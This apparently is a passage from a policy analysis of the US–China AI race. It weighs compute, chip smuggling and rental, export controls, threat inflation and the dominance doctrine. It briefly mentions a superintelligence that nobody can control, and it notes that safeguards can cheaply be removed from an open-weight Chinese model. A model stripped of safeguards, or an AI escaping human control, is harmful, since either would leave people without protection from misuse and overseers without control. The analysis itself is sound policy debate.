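*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes China's rapid expansion of its electricity supply as a way to narrow the gap. American data centre developers face long waits for a grid connection and local bans on construction, according to Columbia Business School's *AI x Data Centers* (2026), while Beijing steers new sites inland, away from crowded city grids.

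Cheap power helps a country that has to use inefficient chips. To match Colossus 2 with its current chips, Horinger would need about 2.3 gigawatts, which China could probably supply. It would also need nearly 1.5 million 910Cs, which is about the total number of AI chips Huawei will make in 2026. So for now China is short of chips, not electricity. If its chip factories catch up, cheap power will matter much more, especially if American sites are still waiting for electricity.

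### Shares of the world's compute, and of the money

Estimates of China's share of world compute range from about 11 to 21 percent, partly because they measure different things:

- In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's known AI chip clusters and China had 15 percent, by Epoch AI's count. That dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total.
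- Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China at around 11 percent, based on who owns the chips and how much power they use. Its share of actual computing is probably lower, since Chinese chips do less with each watt.
- Wu Hequan, a Chinese academician, gave 21 percent for China and 46 percent for the United States, according to Li (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, in the state-run Global Times. These figures appear to cover all computing, not just AI.

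Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. This count is a poor guide to computing power because data centres vary so much in capacity. Colossus 2, for example, has 14 times the computing power of Horinger.

The investment gap looks even wider. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in America and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. *US vs China*, an anonymous website that quotes these Stanford HAI figures, presents them as the price of a "2.7-point lead", a number with no clear meaning. The comparison also overstates the difference because it leaves out Chinese state funds, which invest in AI too.

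Spending by large companies on data centres and equipment is a closer measure of compute. By Luong's figures, large American companies spent about four to nine times as much as large Chinese companies in 2025. American spending has grown since. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years.

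### Smuggled and rented chips

A satellite can locate a data centre but can't show who uses it. Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceX, for example, but Anthropic uses it too. Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in other countries, and analysts who count sites in China miss that capacity.

Nobody knows how much US computing power China rents through the cloud. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report of a South China Morning Post story, puts it at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than Huawei will produce all year, and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only narrow it to between 670,000 and 9 million.

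Smuggling is just as hard to measure. In November 2026, Fortune valued a single smuggling scandal at $2.5 billion. At $30,000 a chip, that would buy about 83,000 H100s, enough for roughly another Horinger.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count all the compute the Chinese AI industry can use. It adds up imports, smuggling, domestic production and rented capacity, and reaches about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A second ChinaTalk estimate, published the next day and based on how much work Chinese AI companies do, was 2.8 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second author already knew the first answer and admitted to a good deal of guesswork. If the total is about right, Colossus 2 alone has two-fifths as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry.

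*Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) points out that American chips and cloud services also help Chinese models spread. When a customer runs a Chinese open-weight model on an American company's computers, the Chinese developer needs no chips of its own to serve that customer.

The US government has now moved to limit Chinese firms' access to rented chips. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, companies need a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule's effect will depend on how many licences the government grants and whether it can identify the final customers.

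### Why the models are only months apart

China's Horinger site reached 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026. The world's largest AI site had reached 80,000 in August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so Horinger was two years behind. Most testers put the best Chinese models only four to eight months behind the best American ones.

Large ratios in compute become fairly short lags because the leaders' compute grows so fast. The record for the largest site has doubled every seven months. If one site has r times as much compute as another, the lag is about

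7 × log₂(r) months,

which gives 27 months for a 14-fold gap. Even a tenfold gap is worth less than two years, so the question is what shortens two years to about six months.

Renting and smuggling give Chinese developers more compute than their country's data centres suggest, which partly explains why they are so close to American developers. Another reason may be that national totals don't show how much compute any one developer has. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* shows that much of the world's supply goes to other companies and uses. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that China could catch up by pooling its chips in a single project, because American chips are split among many companies. But by its own figures, OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent of the world's compute and DeepSeek had barely 1 percent. The gap between those two developers is at least as large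 as the five-to-one ratio it gives for the two countries, so the splitting of American chips among companies can't explain why DeepSeek is so close now.

More efficient training must therefore matter too. A follower can skip many failed experiments because it knows which methods worked, or it can train its own model on the leader's answers. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a small American model that matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to carefully chosen training data. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the scarcity of chips in China to a similar focus on efficiency. But efficiency is a lasting advantage only if rivals can't copy it. Chinese companies publish many of their methods, and an American company can apply them with far more chips.

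### Will export controls widen the gap?

The United States restricts sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Supporters of these *export controls* expect the gap in computing power to widen the gap between American and Chinese models. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argues that tighter controls now could secure a large American lead by 2028. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

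Critics reply that controls push China to build its own chip industry. A Huawei executive quoted in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* claimed that Chinese chip firms had already largely overcome the restrictions. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese chips now have more than half of the home market. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reports that the team used 1,000 Huawei chips.

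Neither achievement shows that Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's. A company can gain market share because the government keeps its rival out, and post-training usually takes much less compute than pretraining. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. The food delivery company Meituan says it has since trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. If Meituan is right, the remaining problem is more the supply of chips than whether they work.

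Both sides could be right, because export controls may hold Chinese models back for several years while giving Huawei the customers and experience it needs to compete in the 2030s. Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's chips find faults in its software, which Huawei can then fix.

The new rule on rented chips offers an early test of how much compute matters. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. If Chinese models fall further behind through 2027 on an unchanged set of benchmarks, that would support the case that compute matters, but it would not settle the question, because American companies are also trying to stop distillation. If the lag stays at four to eight months even though Chinese developers have clearly lost capacity, the controls matter less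 than their supporters think.

The case for self-reliance needs different evidence, above all a leading model pretrained entirely on Chinese chips and a steep rise in Chinese memory production after the foreign stockpile runs out. Chinese companies' purchases when they are free to choose would also be useful evidence, and so far they have mostly preferred Nvidia. Gerke reports in *Huawei Ascend 950DT* that DeepSeek is planning a gigawatt-scale cluster of Huawei chips. At the efficiency Epoch AI expects from Horinger's next building, which will use the same chip, a gigawatt would provide only about a quarter of Colossus 2's present compute, despite the two sites' similar power capacity.

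## Are the AI warnings threat inflation?

By most measures of chips, money and model quality, the United States is still ahead of China, yet Americans keep warning that it is losing. *Threat inflation* means describing a danger as greater than the available evidence supports, which people can do without lying. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions*, a chapter on American defence politics, gives the example of someone who warns a beginner on a gentle ski slope in New Hampshire about avalanches, using true stories from the Canadian Rockies. The speaker leaves out how unlikely an avalanche is in New Hampshire.

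### Why people exaggerate threats

Scholars disagree about how much exaggeration comes from honest error and how much from politics. In the 2002 doctoral thesis *National security panics*, Cramer tested eight explanations for three American panics about the Soviet Union, which peaked in 1950, 1960 and 1980. Officials' uncertainty about Soviet missiles was greatest just after Sputnik in 1957 and had fallen sharply by 1960, when public fear peaked, which counts against the explanation that uncertainty caused the panic. Cramer concluded that domestic politics best explained all three panics, and that election campaigns played a large part in 1960 and 1980.

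The declassified estimates suggest that honest error mattered more than deliberate exaggeration. In February 1960 the lowest official forecast of Soviet missiles for mid-1961 was 35 times too high, and around 1980 the agencies believed Soviet missiles were more accurate than they were. Politicians spread the fear, but intelligence analysts had made the same mistakes in secret estimates that could not win anyone votes.

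The Cato chapter explains why exaggeration so often goes unchallenged. A bigger threat brings money to a small group, such as an armed service, its contractors and the members of Congress with factories in their districts. Each taxpayer pays only a little, so few have reason to study the threat, and secrecy makes it difficult to do so. Officials can also describe the worst case without saying how likely it is. If this account is right, people will exaggerate most where outsiders can't check the facts and no powerful group loses by it.

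AI partly fits the threat inflation account. Outsiders can test Chinese models within days, and the boldest claims about them have not lasted long, but claims about secret military AI are harder to refute. The account also predicts a real argument over chip exports, because controls cost Nvidia sales. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes this argument, in which Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and Anthropic asked for tighter ones. Weak safety rules don't harm any single company as much as export controls harm Nvidia, so warnings about China should meet less resistance when companies use them against regulation.

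Electoral politics explains less of the AI warnings. In 1960 the challenger accused the government of letting America fall behind, but in September 2026 the president said America was leading the race. Both parties talk about competition with China, as part of what *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg, 2025) calls a long bipartisan tradition of persuading people through fear.

A rival's boasts can mislead too, as Khrushchev's did. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* quotes the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warned that AI advances are easy to fake and that other countries might spend heavily trying to copy abilities nobody has. That is a real risk with drone displays on Chinese television, but it has been less of a problem with language models. Moonshot admitted that Kimi K3 trailed the best American models, and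 independent tests gave no reason to distrust Chinese developers' scores more than American developers'.

### The race against a German bomb

The Bulletin article, published in 2022, describes a race in which the other side had dropped out. Many of the scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Nazi Germany would get one first. But in June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials for other weapons. The Americans did not know this and went ahead with the Manhattan Project, which consumed 0.4 percent of the country's economic output in 1944.

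In November 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos captured German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. The papers showed that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards, but nearly everyone else stayed. They tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

The Bulletin article accepts that the scientists were "surely right" to start in 1942, given how little they knew, but argues that better intelligence could have saved a great deal of money, delayed nuclear weapons and left the Soviets with fewer secrets to steal. So a warning can be reasonable at the time and still turn out to be false. The project's last eight months are harder to defend as a race with Germany, though by then it had other purposes, including the war against Japan.

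The 2022 article went on to dismiss some of the "frothier warnings" of an AI gap with China, because the United States and its allies dominated the chip supply chain, high-impact AI research and AI talent. Four years later, only the point about chips still holds without qualification. China now leads in highly cited papers in most AI fields, and about half the researchers at a top conference began their studies there.

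### Who gains from the race story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge University, has made the most sweeping case against the warnings. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025), he wrote that the story of America and China racing to dominate the world through AI started as "a fiction" and in important ways still is one. In that story, both countries are racing to build *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any human, because the winner will dominate the world for good. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he finds that almost everyone who promotes this story is in the West. He does not deny that Chinese and American companies compete.

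The Transformer article, by one of his co-authors, describes people who have gained from the story:

- In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
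- Alexandr Wang of Scale AI bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling President Trump that America "must win the AI war". His company had won a $249 million defence deal in 2022.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival was at stake. He then started a hedge fund, now worth more than $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

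These examples show motives, but a person with a motive can still be right. Robert Kahn of DARPA was asking for money in 1982 when he correctly pointed out that Japan had overtaken America in memory chips. Sceptics have interests too. Nvidia, for example, wants to sell chips to China. The article also discloses that Transformer's main funder, a foundation, paid for two of the research groups behind the Biden administration's thinking about the race.

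Warnings that change with the speaker's interests are more revealing. Mark Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square in 2016, while Facebook was courting the Chinese government. Two years later, when senators questioned him about Facebook's handling of personal data, he warned that new restrictions could make America fall behind Chinese competitors. China's technology industry had grown in the meantime, but Facebook also had a greater need for an argument against regulation.

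### The race as an argument against regulation

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for this argument that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. OpenAI, in its advice to the White House, described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state AI laws could undermine national security. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation made the same case when the House of Representatives voted for it in May 2025, though the ban never became law. Lawfare quotes a lobbyist who said that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

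The argument works only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, if safety rules slow development a lot, and if the lead makes the country safer than the rules would. Abiri disputes all three. To show that leads don't last, Abiri notes that the performance gap fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Those figures look like the Arena percentages, which have no clear meaning, but measured lags of several months support the same point. The evidence that rules don't slow companies down is weaker, because much of the research is about environmental regulation.

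China's AI industry is one of the most heavily regulated in the world, and its developers have still stayed within months of the Americans. But Beijing has also made concessions to speed. In 2023 it dropped a draft requirement that companies get a licence before offering generative AI services, while keeping its security assessments and political censorship.

If Chinese developers can match an American advance within months, as Abiri argues, the officials who warned that China was catching up had a point. But the argument undermines the proposed remedy, since a few extra months of lead may not be worth giving up permanent rules.

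### Kahl's divided lead

Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, accepts that America and China are competing but rejects the idea of a single finish line. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he wrote that American companies had about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent. He expected America to keep a narrow lead in model quality, while China might lead in spreading cheaper models abroad and in putting AI into robots, factories and vehicles, and neither lead would automatically bring the other.

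Graylin gives figures for China in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. China accounts for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations. Users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, and in April 2026 four of its six most-used models were Chinese.

None of these figures directly measures how much useful work AI is doing. Most factory robots repeat fixed movements and need little AI, so the robot figure mainly shows that China has many automated factories where it could use AI. One user can download a model many times. OpenRouter makes it easy to switch to a cheaper model, so it probably attracts customers who care about price, while many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

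Better evidence comes from individual companies. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China collected documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, and concluded that American businesses chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good. Graylin reports that a coding model Cursor had presented as its own was a modified version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

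Kahl's argument weakens the claim that America is losing the AI race as a whole, but makes it more plausible that America could lose parts of it. Kahl also assumes that a lead in models will not carry over into everything else, though some of the people who take the race most seriously think it will.

### If AI speeds up AI research

Amadori and colleagues call this belief the dominance doctrine and set it out in steps. At some point AI systems can do most of the work of AI research. Progress then no longer depends on how fast human researchers can think, and each generation of AI builds a better one more quickly. Whoever reaches that point first pulls further ahead, uses the advantage to invent new weapons and defences, and can eventually disarm every rival with little loss to itself.

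A simple calculation shows why even a short lead might matter. If both sides follow the same path and one is some months behind,

leader's advantage = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

If capability doubles every eight months, a leader six months ahead is about 1.7 times as capable as its rival. If AI researchers cut the doubling time to one month, the same six-month lead makes it 64 times as capable. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think AI coding agents may already show the early stages of this speedup. Even Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks it plausible that a leader could one day make its advantage permanent.

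Several of these steps could fail. Research also needs experiments, which take chips and time. A rival might steal or copy the software, and Graylin points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Armed forces are also slow to use what laboratories invent. Graylin cites reports that planners of the 2026 Iran operations used a 20-month-old version of Claude because newer models had not yet passed security certification. If an army is that far behind its own country's laboratories, it gains little when those laboratories are six months ahead of China's.

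Even if every step holds, the argument doesn't show that America is behind. If chips limit how fast AI can improve itself, America has the better chance of getting there first because it has seven times as many as China. The doctrine is a reason to worry about losing a small lead, but its supporters need separate evidence that America is losing its lead.

### When a doubtful warning is worth acting on

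A government may have to act before it knows whether a warning is true. Let p be the probability that it is true, M the cost of ignoring a true warning and F the cost of acting on a false one. On average, acting is the cheaper choice if

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F ÷ (F + M).

If ignoring a true warning does ten times as much harm as acting on a false one, a government should act whenever the chance that the warning is true is above one in eleven, or about 9 percent. By this reasoning, the Manhattan Project was a sensible response to the threat of a German atomic bomb, even though that threat turned out not to exist. The chance that a warning is true is also not negligible, since American forecasters underestimated Soviet missile forces for most of the 1960s.

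Much of the disagreement over AI is about F, the harm a false alarm would do. If a false alarm only wastes money, F is small and even a weak warning justifies a response. Rendall and colleagues think F could be enormous, because a race might lead to war, or to companies building a superintelligence that nobody can control. If F is as large as M, the harm from ignoring a real threat, a response is justified only when the warning is more likely true than false. People who agree about how strong China is can therefore still disagree about what to do.

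The chairmen of the two House committees emphasise M. They cite Huawei and ZTE, whose equipment became the subject of a $5 billion removal programme, and DJI, the Chinese drone maker. Police forces, farmers and power companies had already adopted DJI's products by the time Washington restricted new foreign models in December 2025. By the chairmen's own account, America responded slowly to threats it had already noticed. The examples also show that depending on cheap Chinese products can be costly whether or not China has the better technology. And the chairmen picked warnings that they believe came true, just as sceptics pick ones that did not, such as the bomber and missile gaps.

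The committees also wrote that nobody can still assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in critical areas such as cybersecurity. Their evidence was an American developer's report in September 2026 that the newest model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. Five months is hardly different from six, and it falls within the range the British testers had found.

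The committees have a stronger case about who can use such a model. Removing the safeguards from Zhipu's open-weight model costs only a few thousand dollars, which is dangerous even if China never catches up.

### What Beijing seems to want

It is hard to argue that Americans invented the AI rivalry, because Chinese leaders also describe AI as a contest between powerful countries. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". In April 2025 Xi called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. The computer scientist Gao Wen, writing in the Communist Party's main newspaper, called AI a "strategic commanding height" in competition among major powers.

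There is much less evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer describes as Beijing's most comprehensive AI strategy, is about using AI throughout the economy and never mentions AGI. China's top planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The five-year plan released in March 2026 promises to "explore development paths" for general AI, but it doesn't commit the government to any particular path.

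Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, would give little weight to mild language from Beijing. They argue that China wants to overturn the American-led world order, and that it calls for international AI rules because it would break them while America obeyed. But they also argue that China is behind in advanced models and chips, and so would gain if everyone else slowed down. One can therefore distrust Beijing completely and still reject the claim that it has taken the lead.

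Spending is harder to fake than a speech, but it is also ambiguous. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. China may be less interested in AGI, or it may only have less capital and fewer chips. Some Chinese companies are certainly interested. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's main objective.

Beijing's response to Nvidia's H200 chip helps distinguish between the two explanations. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the chip. Beijing then required Chinese companies to get its permission too, and by spring 2026 the American commerce secretary's remarks suggested that Nvidia had sold them none. If Beijing were convinced that the first country to reach superintelligence would rule the world, it probably wouldn't hold up deliveries of better chips. Its caution makes more sense if it wants a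 self-sufficient chip industry and is prepared to wait.

### Can warnings start a race?

China may not be racing to superintelligence now, but Rendall and colleagues think it could feel compelled to start if it believes America is. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports the same fear among contributors to a Cambridge University essay collection. Beijing would have some grounds for that belief. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, and the White House's 2025 plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance.

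China's 2017 plan to lead in AI came before most of the American warnings, so the warnings did not create that ambition. But they may have affected how China pursues it. Fear of a Chinese lead helped produce the export controls, which gave Beijing a stronger reason to build its own chips. Americans then issued new warnings about China's progress in chips.

Believing that a race is close can be dangerous even if neither government wants a race. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes a model in which technology races are especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched. In the same model, safety work can increase the risk by encouraging each side to deploy immature systems sooner.

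So far there is little evidence that the warnings are changing Chinese policy. Transformer notes that Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would require. But Samm Sacks, an American researcher on Chinese technology policy, was in Shanghai when the White House published its plan, and a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.
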